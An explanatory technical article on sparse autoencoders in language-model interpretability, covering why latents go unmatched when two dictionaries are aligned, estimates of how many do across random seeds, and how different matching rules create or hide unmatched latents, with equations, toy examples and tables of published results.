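# Interpreting the latents left unmatched when two feature decompositions are aligned

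## What is an unmatched latent?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, into a large set of learned components called latents. This set is the SAE's dictionary. One latent might respond to adverbs of frequency such as "often" and another to percent signs, and researchers read such latents as clues to what the language model represents. Two dictionaries of the same network rarely contain the same latents, so when researchers pair the latents that resemble each other, some on each side are left without a partner. These are the unmatched latents, and they can be the majority. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found partners for only 30% of latents in two SAEs of the language model Llama 3 8B that differed only in their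 random starting weights.

Unmatched latents matter because people have hoped that an SAE would recover the one true list of a network's parts. A researcher could then check that list for, say, anything to do with lying. Paulo and Belrose point out that this hope presupposes a unique decomposition. An unmatched latent looks like evidence against uniqueness, but it can arise in several different ways.

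### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector, which later layers use as input. In GPT-2 small, the vector that runs from layer to layer (the residual stream) has 768 entries. Individual entries are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes a suspected cause called superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons and so gives each property a direction in activation space (a combination of neurons) instead of its own neuron.

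An SAE is trained to find such directions, and it needs more of them than the vector has entries. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 units. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical example. In "Sally threw the ball to me", an SAE might split the activation vector at "me" into three parts, one each for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports.

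Write $x$ for the activation vector, with $n$ entries, and $m$ for the number of latents, which is the dictionary's width. The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder then adds up the latents' contributions to rebuild the vector:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the nonnegative activation of latent $i$; $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, a vector in the same space as $x$; and $b$ is a bias, a constant vector the decoder adds on every token. The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero, so a token may activate only a few dozen of the thousands of latents. Training usually holds every $d_i$ at length one, so $f_i(x)$ is the length of the vector that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction. Without this constraint, doubling $d_i$ and halving $f_i(x)$ would leave the output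 unchanged.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) vary widely in how many latents they have. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 small. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

Something has to force the activations to be sparse, and the choice of method turns out to affect how well dictionaries match. The older method takes $\sigma$ to be the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds an L1 penalty to the training loss:

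$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction, the second penalizes total activation, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance. Any reduction in activation lowers the second term, so active latents fire more weakly than good reconstruction requires, a bias known as shrinkage. Gao and colleagues avoided it with the TopK function, which keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, and the experimenter sets the number of active latents directly. Two other variants are common in this literature. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more active latents than others, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which it outputs zero.

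Some latents die during training, meaning that they stop firing altogether. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures, and that 7% died in their 16-million-latent SAE when they did. A dead latent still has a decoder direction, so a comparison of directions may count it as unmatched even though it adds nothing to any reconstruction.

No SAE rebuilds the activation vector perfectly. The remainder is the reconstruction error,

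$$e(x) = x - \hat{x}$$

which Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call dark matter. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put it at 1 to 15% of the variance of $x$ for the SAEs they trained on Pythia-70M, a small open model. An error that looks small can still matter to the network. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the output of their largest SAE in place of the true activations, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

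### Latents and features

A latent is part of the tool and consists of an encoder, which determines when the latent fires, and a decoder direction. A feature is a property that the network itself represents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, and Paulo and Belrose also reserve "feature" for the concept that a latent may stand for. However, Anthropic called the learned units themselves features in 2023, and many papers still do, so "30% of features are shared" sounds like a finding about the network even though latents were measured.

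In a toy example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes, six features in all. A small SAE might learn one latent for each feature. A larger one might learn nine latents, one for each combination, because a blue square then needs one active latent ("blue square") instead of two ("blue" and "square"), which is sparser. None of the nine latents corresponds to one of the six features, yet both dictionaries can describe every coloured shape.

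Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that latents track features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every vector exactly by having a latent for every point in the space, but it would reveal no structure.

### Why dictionaries need aligning

Latent 412 in one dictionary has no special relation to latent 412 in another. If you shuffle the rows of a trained SAE's encoder and the columns of its decoder in the same way, it computes exactly the same function with the same latents, but comparing it with the original by index would show almost no agreement. You therefore have to decide which latents to compare before you can ask whether two dictionaries agree.

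That decision depends on a matching rule, which consists of a measure of similarity between latents, a method of assigning partners, and usually a threshold below which a pair doesn't count. A common measure is the cosine similarity of decoder directions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The threshold for this measure is often 0.7. A latent is shared if it has a counterpart under the rule and unmatched if it doesn't. A latent that is unmatched under one rule may therefore be shared under another.

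Papers use different names for unmatched latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) called them "orphan" latents in the preprint and "unpaired" latents in the published version. Leask and colleagues call them "novel", which includes an interpretation, since their glossary takes a low similarity to indicate that the latent captures information the other dictionary did not represent.

Researchers make three kinds of comparison.

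In a comparison of two seeds, the SAEs have the same width and training data and differ only in their random starting weights. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Their procedure assigned it to a latent in the other SAE that fired on characters embedded in longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, which let them estimate each latent's reappearance probability, the chance that it has a match in a dictionary trained from another seed.

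Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of different widths and found a latent for the phrase "make sure" in the one with 1,536 latents. The nearest latents in the 768-latent dictionary had a similarity to it of about 0.3.

To compare two different models, researchers often train a single dictionary on both. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design, called a crosscoder. Each latent in a two-model crosscoder has one decoder direction per model, and the question becomes whether the latent belongs to both models or only one.

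### Where the content of an unmatched latent can go

For two seeds or two widths, a simple piece of bookkeeping limits what an unmatched latent can be. Call the dictionaries $A$ and $B$, and let both describe the same activation vector $x$. Apply any matching rule. Let $M_A$ be the sum of the contributions $f_i(x)d_i$ from $A$'s matched latents, and $U_A$ the sum from its unmatched latents. Since the error is by definition whatever the reconstruction leaves out, the following holds exactly on every token:

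$$x = b_A + M_A + U_A + e_A$$

$$x = b_B + M_B + U_B + e_B$$

Subtracting one line from the other and rearranging gives

$$U_A - U_B = (M_B - M_A) + (e_B - e_A) + (b_B - b_A)$$

Whatever $A$'s unmatched latents add to the reconstruction must also appear somewhere in $B$'s decomposition of the same vector. It may come from $B$'s unmatched latents, or from differences between the two decompositions' matched latents, biases, or errors.

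As a small example, suppose dictionaries $A$ and $B$ each have two latents and decompose the vector $x = (5, 4, 4)$. Both have a latent with direction $(1, 0, 0)$, and these two match. $A$'s other latent has direction $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, and $B$'s has direction $(0, 1, 0)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.6, so both are unmatched at a threshold of 0.7. On $x$, $A$'s matched latent fires at 4 and its unmatched latent at 5, while $B$'s fire at 3 and 4, respectively.

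| Part of the sum | Dictionary A | Dictionary B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Matched latent | (4, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| Unmatched latent | (0, 3, 4) | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 1, −4) |
| Error | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 3) | (1, −1, 3) |
| Total | (5, 4, 4) | (5, 4, 4) | (0, 0, 0) |

The left side of the identity is $(0, 3, 4) - (0, 4, 0) = (0, -1, 4)$. The right side is also $(-1, 0, 0) + (1, -1, 3) + (0, 0, 1) = (0, -1, 4)$. $A$'s unmatched latent contributes 3 to the second entry and 4 to the third. $B$'s unmatched latent covers the second entry more fully, contributing 4. Of the 4 in the third entry, $B$'s bias supplies 1 and the remaining 3 are in $B$'s error. $A$'s unmatched latent is therefore partly a rearrangement of something $B$ also has and partly something $B$ missed.

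The identity holds for any matching rule and any two dictionaries of the same vector, including badly trained ones. A stricter rule moves latents from $M$ to $U$ without changing either reconstruction. Because the identity holds so generally, it is not evidence for any particular interpretation of the unmatched latents, but experimenters can use it to decide which quantities to measure.

The matched terms need not cancel. Two latents that just pass a threshold of 0.7, each firing at strength 1, differ by a vector of length $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.77$, which is most of the length of either one. Matched latents can also fire at different strengths. If $A$ is a ReLU dictionary with shrinkage and $B$ is a TopK dictionary, $M_A$ and $M_B$ may differ even where the directions agree perfectly.

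The contributions of matched and unmatched latents also add as vectors, not as shares of variance. Suvorikova and colleagues measure the size of a latent by its activation energy, the mean of $f_i(x)^2$, and show that the energy of a sum of latents includes a cross term for every pair that fires together in non-perpendicular directions. For example, two latents that always fire together at strength 1, with a cosine of 0.5, each have energy 1, but their sum has energy 3. The percentage of a dictionary's energy held by unmatched latents therefore does not translate directly into a percentage of the reconstruction.

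Both dictionaries must describe the same $x$ on the same scale. Gao and colleagues, for example, centre each vector and rescale it to unit length before passing it to the SAE. To compare such a dictionary with one trained on raw activations, one would first have to undo that step.

With two models, the identity fails because the second model produces a different vector $y$ on the same token. The subtraction then leaves an extra term $x - y$ on the right-hand side, which can be as large as the activations themselves. Even models with the same architecture and training data may arrange their activation spaces differently. A LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, reports a test on nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds, in which applying one copy's SAE to another copy's activations failed catastrophically.

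### The candidate readings

An unmatched latent in dictionary $A$ could be any of the following, and sometimes more than one of them:

- It is a product of the matching rule: $B$ has a reasonable counterpart, but the similarity measure, the assignment method or the threshold kept the two apart.
- It carries content that $B$ also has in a different arrangement, as "blue square" does when $B$ has "blue" and "square".
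- It is noise, a direction that training settled on by accident and that corresponds to no feature of the network.
- It captures a rare feature, one that occurs on so few tokens that some training runs pick it up and others don't.
- It captures information that $B$ failed to reconstruct, so that its content sits in $B$'s error.
- It reflects a real disagreement, in which the two dictionaries support incompatible accounts of how the network represents things.
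- Where $A$ and $B$ come from different models, it marks a feature that one model has and the other lacks.

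## How many latents are left unmatched?

When two SAEs differ only in their random seed, published estimates of the share of latents left unmatched range from under 10% to 70%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers train the SAEs and what they count as unmatched.

### Two seeds, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of Pythia-160M's sixth MLP (the block of neurons inside a layer). They trained every SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. To pair the latents of two SAEs, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

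By this rule, 42% of latents were shared and 58% were unmatched. In Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared and 70% were unmatched, for a pair of much larger dictionaries with 131,000 latents each.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of an SAE's latents had no partner in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new seed, the share with no match in eight tries would be $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%. The real figure is more than 25 times higher, so latents must differ greatly in how readily they recur. The unmatched share also fell slowly as they added seeds, and a power law with a constant offset fitted the decline significantly better than one without. If that fit holds beyond nine seeds, some latents would remain unmatched however many SAEs one trained.

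All three figures are the same in the January 2025 preprint and the ICLR 2026 version. In the preprint, Paulo and Belrose suggested, based on the 42% figure, that close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed. That sentence is not in the published paper, and the nine-seed count is a reason to be careful with its claim. If 58% of latents are unmatched in a typical pairing and 35% are unmatched in all eight pairings, then about two fifths of the latents unmatched in one pairing have a partner in some other seed.

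### Reappearance probability

The 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues used to estimate reappearance probabilities were TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, trained on 1 billion tokens of activations from the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. One SAE serves as the anchor. For each of its latents, the estimator is the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contain a sufficiently similar decoder direction:

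$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\left(d_i,\, d_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7 \right\}$$

Here $d_i$ is the anchor latent's decoder direction, $d_j^{(s)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in SAE $s$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the seeds are independent, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, so the standard error of $\hat{p}_i$ is at most about 0.05. With only eight comparisons, it could be as large as 0.18.

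With 95 comparisons, a latent is unstable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05 (no more than 4 matches) and stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 (91 or more). The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. In the paper's comparison of SAE types, 9.8% of latents in this setting were unstable and 52.2% were stable.

The remaining 38% of latents fall between the two cutoffs. Gerasimov and colleagues describe the distribution as having most of its weight near the two ends, and many of these latents are just below the upper cutoff (at least 6% of the dictionary lies between 0.90 and 0.95). But the 38% must average roughly 0.6 for the overall mean to be 0.75, so many of them appear in some runs and not in others.

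### Why the two studies' figures differ

Paulo and Belrose's 58% is the share of latents unmatched in one pairing, while Gerasimov and colleagues' 9.8% is the share unmatched in nearly all pairings. We can compare the studies using the average of $1 - \hat{p}_i$ over the dictionary, which is the share unmatched in an average pairing. This is about 25% for the GPT-2 SAEs. The cutoffs limit how much each group of latents can contribute to this average.

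| Group | Share of the dictionary | Contribution to the 25% unmatched in an average pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 9.8% | 9.3 to 9.8 points |
| In between | 38.0% | 12.6 to 15.7 points |
| Stable | 52.2% | 0 to 2.6 points |

Fewer than two fifths of the latents unmatched in one pairing therefore belong to the unstable group. The rest would usually have a decent chance of appearing in another run. Two SAEs alone aren't enough to tell the two kinds apart, and a claim about unstable latents does not necessarily apply to the unmatched latents of a single pair.

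The corresponding fraction in Paulo and Belrose's data looks higher, since 35 is about three fifths of 58. But eight comparisons can easily miss a latent that sometimes reappears. A latent with a 10% chance of reappearing in any given seed has a 43% chance of no match in eight seeds, whereas in 95 seeds it would have nine or ten matches on average and usually fall outside the unstable group.

Even in a like-for-like comparison, the gap between 58% and 25% is large. The assignment method explains little of it, because both groups found that one-to-one matching and a simple nearest-direction search gave nearly the same set of shared latents. Paulo and Belrose's encoder condition is a more likely explanation, because Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, and an added requirement can only reduce the number of shared latents.

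The model and the width also differ, but they don't seem to fully explain the difference in results. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, and between 53% and 57% of latents were stable at each of the three layers they tried. An average pair of these SAEs must therefore share at least half of their latents, compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42% for the same model and width. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained their SAEs far less than Paulo and Belrose did, which should have made matches rarer. The two groups used different activation sites as well, one using MLP outputs and the other the residual stream. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap at the MLP than in the residual stream for GPT-2 and for another small model, SmolLM, but not for Pythia. Measuring how much each of these differences contributes would require runs that change one at a time.

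### Width, sparsity and activation function

Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlap less. Gerasimov and colleagues' results are more mixed. They tested three widths, from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, at three layers in each of three models. Between the smallest and largest width, the unstable share rose in five of the nine cases and fell in four. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M it jumped from 6.2% to 46.8%, while at layer 4 of GPT-2 it dropped from 21.9% to 8.8%. The stable share fell in seven cases. So width usually costs some stability, but one can't assume that a wider dictionary has a larger unstable group. (Small gaps in this study also deserve some caution. The basic GPT-2 setting has 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable latents in this comparison, against the 9.8% and 52.2% above.)

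The two groups agree that a larger $k$ means fewer shared latents and that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty match better than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose cite the difference between ReLU and TopK SAEs, along with smaller dictionaries, when they discuss earlier work that found more than 90% of latents shared between GPT-2 seeds, including work by Leask and colleagues.

Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 also includes explained variance, the share of the activation vectors' variance that the reconstruction captures. All of these SAEs have 16,384 latents.

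| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
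| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once. ReLU SAEs have almost no unstable latents, but they reconstruct worse than any TopK SAE in the table, including the one with only 32 active latents. The apparent trade-off between stability and reconstruction is less clear for JumpReLU, which with 93 active latents has the same explained variance as TopK with 80 and less than a third as many unstable latents.

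Gerasimov and colleagues tried two other ways to raise stability. Giving more weight in the training loss to directions in which activations vary little reduced the unstable share but hurt reconstruction substantially. Pooling decoder directions from several SAEs worked better. They removed near-duplicates, built a new dictionary from the directions with the highest reappearance probability, and trained it briefly. This dictionary had far fewer unstable latents and nearly the original explained variance. The method requires training several SAEs first, so the result doesn't show that one training run could do the same.

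### More training and more data

Longer training makes dictionaries more alike, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. As training lengthened, the share of unstable latents fell early, then levelled off near 8%, while the share of stable latents kept rising by ever smaller amounts. Undertraining therefore explains some of the unstable latents in this setting, but apparently not the remaining 8% or so.

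Matches can become rare with very little training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched each to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's rule, with both the encoder and decoder conditions. The table gives the percentage of latents shared with the reference.

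| Model | SAE type | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

An SAE can reconstruct activations nearly as well as its reference while sharing almost none of the reference's latents under the 0.7 rule. One standard test of reconstruction replaces the real activations with the SAE's output and measures how much of the language model's predictive ability remains, on a scale where deleting the activations scores 0. A BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B scored 0.984 after 5 million tokens, and its 500-million-token counterpart scored 0.989.

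Many of these unmatched latents had a recognizable partner. For the Gemma BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder assignments agreed on the partner for 66.6% of latents. But the average decoder similarity was only 0.454, so most of them fell below the threshold.

The two SAEs in each comparison probably also started from the same random weights. Ghosh and colleagues varied only the data within a comparison, and in two of the three example pairs they give, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). With independent starting weights, any one pair would have less than a 1 in 16,000 chance of this. A common start tends to make dictionaries more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection began from one seed, and they suspect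 that another group's success in matching those SAEs across layers depended on it. If a common start made the dictionaries more alike here too, SAEs trained from different seeds on this little data would share even fewer latents than those in the table.

### A score without a threshold

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic about how consistent SAEs can be. They propose a score called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of $m$ latents each, it is the average similarity of decoder directions under the best one-to-one assignment $\pi$:

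$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{m} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| \cos\left(d_i^{A},\, d_{\pi(i)}^{B}\right) \right|$$

A score of 1 means the two dictionaries contain the same directions, up to order and sign. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents scored about 0.80 on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M. This is close to a best case, because Song and colleagues kept the highest-scoring training configuration for each SAE type.

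PW-MCC is an average similarity, so a score of 0.80 does not tell us what share of latents are matched. If every similarity were exactly 0.80, all latents would pass a threshold of 0.7. The same average could also come from about a third of the latents at 1 and the rest just under 0.7, in which case about two thirds would fail. Song and colleagues give a breakdown for one pair of TopK SAEs, in which about 17% of the matched pairs have a similarity below 0.58. At least that share of latents would be unmatched at 0.7, which is compatible with the 25% for GPT-2.

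The ranking of SAE types is harder to reconcile. TopK and BatchTopK had the highest PW-MCC of the seven types that Song and colleagues tested, and the standard ReLU SAE did worse, which is the reverse of what both seed studies found on GPT-2. This may be partly because PW-MCC averages over every latent, and the standard SAE had many rarely active latents whose low similarity pulled its average down. The use of Pythia probably isn't enough to explain the reversal, because Ghosh and colleagues found more shared latents with ReLU than with BatchTopK on the same model, although they compared amounts of data instead of seeds. Training length may also matter, because BatchTopK began with low consistency in Song and colleagues' runs, overtook other types, and was still improving at the end. They also saw no strong trade-off between consistency and reconstruction. The finding that TopK dictionaries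 are less reproducible has so far been shown only for particular set-ups and measures, and it may not hold for TopK SAEs in general.

### Replacing the encoder

Some of the disagreement between runs may come from the encoder. An SAE's encoder has to compute all the activations in a single step, and for a given dictionary there are usually better ones. Sparse coding finds them by solving an optimization problem separately for each activation vector:

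$$f(x) = \arg\min_{f \ge 0} \; \frac{1}{2}\Big\| x - b - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, used synthetic data with known directions and activations to measure how much accuracy is lost when the encoder computes activations in a single step. Their ReLU SAE recovered the 3,072 true directions almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98, but its activations had a correlation of only 0.833 with the true ones. Optimizing the activations for each sample, with the dictionary fixed, raised the correlation to 0.975. During ordinary training the dictionary learns from the encoder's imperfect activations, and Choi and colleagues suspect that this leads different runs to learn different dictionaries.

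Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning therefore uses sparse coding throughout training. It also re-estimates the active latents' strengths without the L1 penalty, which removes shrinkage, and it penalizes latents that fire together and point in similar directions. On activations from two vision and two language models, the average similarity of matched decoder directions across seeds was 17.6% higher than the average for six SAE types, and the agreement in how strongly matched latents fired was 35.9% higher.

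These are relative gains over an average, so the advantage over the best of the six is smaller. They come from the whole method, not sparse coding alone. They are also gains in average similarity, which, like PW-MCC, doesn't translate directly into a number of unmatched latents. Still, every method used the same language and vision models, so at least some of the disagreement between ordinary SAEs must come from how they are trained.

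## Can the matching procedure create or hide unmatched latents?

A matching rule can leave a latent unmatched even though the other dictionary contains a good counterpart. It can also hide an unmatched latent by pairing it with one that does something different. We can see both errors in the toy example of coloured shapes, where we know what every latent means.

Let dictionary $A$ have nine latents, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, and let $B$ have six, one for each colour and each shape. Suppose the network represents these six features as orthogonal unit vectors, and a blue square produces the vector $u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{square}}$. $B$ reconstructs this vector with two latents, each firing at strength 1. $A$ reconstructs it with one latent, which has direction $(u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$ and fires at strength $\sqrt{2}$. Both reconstructions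 are exact, so neither dictionary misses anything. Yet anywhere from none to all nine of $A$'s latents can be unmatched, depending on the matching rule.

### Four measures of similarity

The decoder cosine, $\cos(d_j, d_k)$, compares the directions that two latents add to the reconstruction. It is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ between "blue square" and "blue", and between every other combination and each of its parts. Some researchers take the absolute value, as in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026). Two latents with opposite directions then have a similarity of 1, even though they push the reconstruction in opposite ways because activations are never negative.

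The encoder cosine compares latents' encoder rows and ignores their biases. Two latents with the same row but different biases have an encoder cosine of 1, even if one fires far more often. In the example, "blue square" can have a row halfway between the two feature directions and a negative bias that keeps it from firing unless both features are present. Its encoder cosine with "blue" would also be 0.707.

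Activation similarity ignores directions altogether and asks whether two latents fire on the same tokens, and how strongly:

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

The averages run over some chosen text. The ratio is 1 if the two activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together. If the nine combinations are equally common, "blue" fires at strength 1 on a third of the tokens and "blue square" fires at $\sqrt{2}$ on a ninth of them. The numerator is $\sqrt{2}/9$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{1/3 \times 2/9}$, so the ratio is 0.577.

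Causal similarity compares what happens to the network's output when one removes each latent. Write $F$ for the layers that turn the activation vector into an output. Removing latent $j$ changes the output by $\Delta_j(x) = F(x - f_j(x)d_j) - F(x)$, and the similarity is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle \Delta_j, \Delta_k \rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_k\|^2}}$$

Suvorikova and colleagues show that if $F$ is linear, with matrix $J$, the causal similarity of two latents equals their activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between $Jd_j$ and $Jd_k$. If the later layers respond equally to all six features, the causal similarity of "blue square" and "blue" is $0.577 \times 0.707 \approx 0.41$.

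Suvorikova and colleagues proved with two constructions that decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently, even when reconstruction is perfect. In the first, every activation vector is a positive number $z$ times a fixed direction $g$. A dictionary can represent this with two latents that both have direction $g$, one firing when $z$ is at most 2 and the other when $z$ is larger. Their decoder cosine is 1, but they never fire together, so their activation similarity is 0. In the second, every activation vector is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ perpendicular. Two latents with these directions both fire at strength $z$ on every token, so their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0.

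A high decoder cosine doesn't guarantee a similar effect on the output either. Two directions can share a large component $u$ and differ only in a small one, $+0.1v$ in one and $-0.1v$ in the other, which gives them a cosine of 0.98. If the later layers respond only to $v$, removing one latent shifts the output in the opposite direction from removing the other.

The constructions show what can happen, but not how often it does. In trained SAEs, the measures tend to agree. Paulo and Belrose found a strong correlation between encoder and decoder cosines on Pythia-160M, and where the encoder and decoder assignments gave a latent different partners, both cosines were usually low.

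### Assigning partners

Nearest-neighbour matching takes each latent in $A$, finds the most similar latent in $B$, and counts a match if the similarity reaches the threshold. Several latents may share one partner, so the dictionaries can have different widths. The result depends on which dictionary you start from. In the example, each of the nine combinations has a similarity of 0.707 to its nearest colour or shape, so none is unmatched at a threshold of 0.70, but all nine are at 0.75.

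Mutual nearest-neighbour matching keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's nearest, so the number of pairs can't exceed the smaller dictionary's width. The example has exact ties, since "blue square" is as close to "blue" as to "square". If ties go to whichever latent comes first in the list, and the colours come before the shapes, only three pairs are mutual, which leaves six combinations and three shapes unmatched. Exact ties are unlikely in real dictionaries, but when two candidates are almost equally close, small chance differences in training can determine which one is matched.

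One-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm maximizes the total similarity, and the experimenter then discards the pairs below the threshold. If the dictionaries differ in width, some latents in the larger one can't have partners. In the example, six combinations are matched to a colour or a shape with a similarity of 0.707 and three are left unmatched, although nothing distinguishes those three from the other six. Leask and colleagues trained GPT-2 dictionaries with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents. One-to-one matching between the smallest and the largest would leave at least 99% of the larger dictionary unmatched, whatever its latents contained.

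With equal widths the surplus disappears, but every latent now receives a partner, however poor. That is how the latent for Supreme Court citations came to be paired with one for characters inside longer words. The threshold removes such pairs. It can't repair a subtler problem, which is that the best total may require giving up a good pair. Suppose two latents in $A$ have these similarities to two latents in $B$:

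| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| $a_2$ | 0.72 | 0.30 |

Pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$ gives a total similarity of 1.25, while pairing $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ gives 1.32. The algorithm therefore chooses the second assignment, and at a threshold of 0.7 $a_1$ becomes unmatched even though $B$ contains a near-copy of it. A greedy method, which repeatedly takes the most similar remaining pair, would match $a_1$ with $b_1$ and leave $a_2$ unmatched.

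Optimal transport drops the requirement that a latent has a single partner. Give each latent in $A$ a weight $a_j$ and each latent in $B$ a weight $b_k$, with both sets of weights adding up to 1. The weights may be equal within each dictionary, or proportional to activation energy as in the work of Suvorikova and colleagues. A transport plan is a table of nonnegative numbers $P_{jk}$ that records how much of latent $j$'s weight goes to latent $k$. Its rows must add up to the weights in $A$ and its columns to the weights in $B$:

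$$\sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \qquad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k$$

Of all such tables, we choose the plan with the lowest total cost $\sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk}$, where $c_{jk} = 2 - 2s_{jk}$ and $s_{jk}$ is the chosen similarity. The fraction $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the share of latent $j$ that goes to latent $k$. These shares can also describe how a general latent splits into specific ones.

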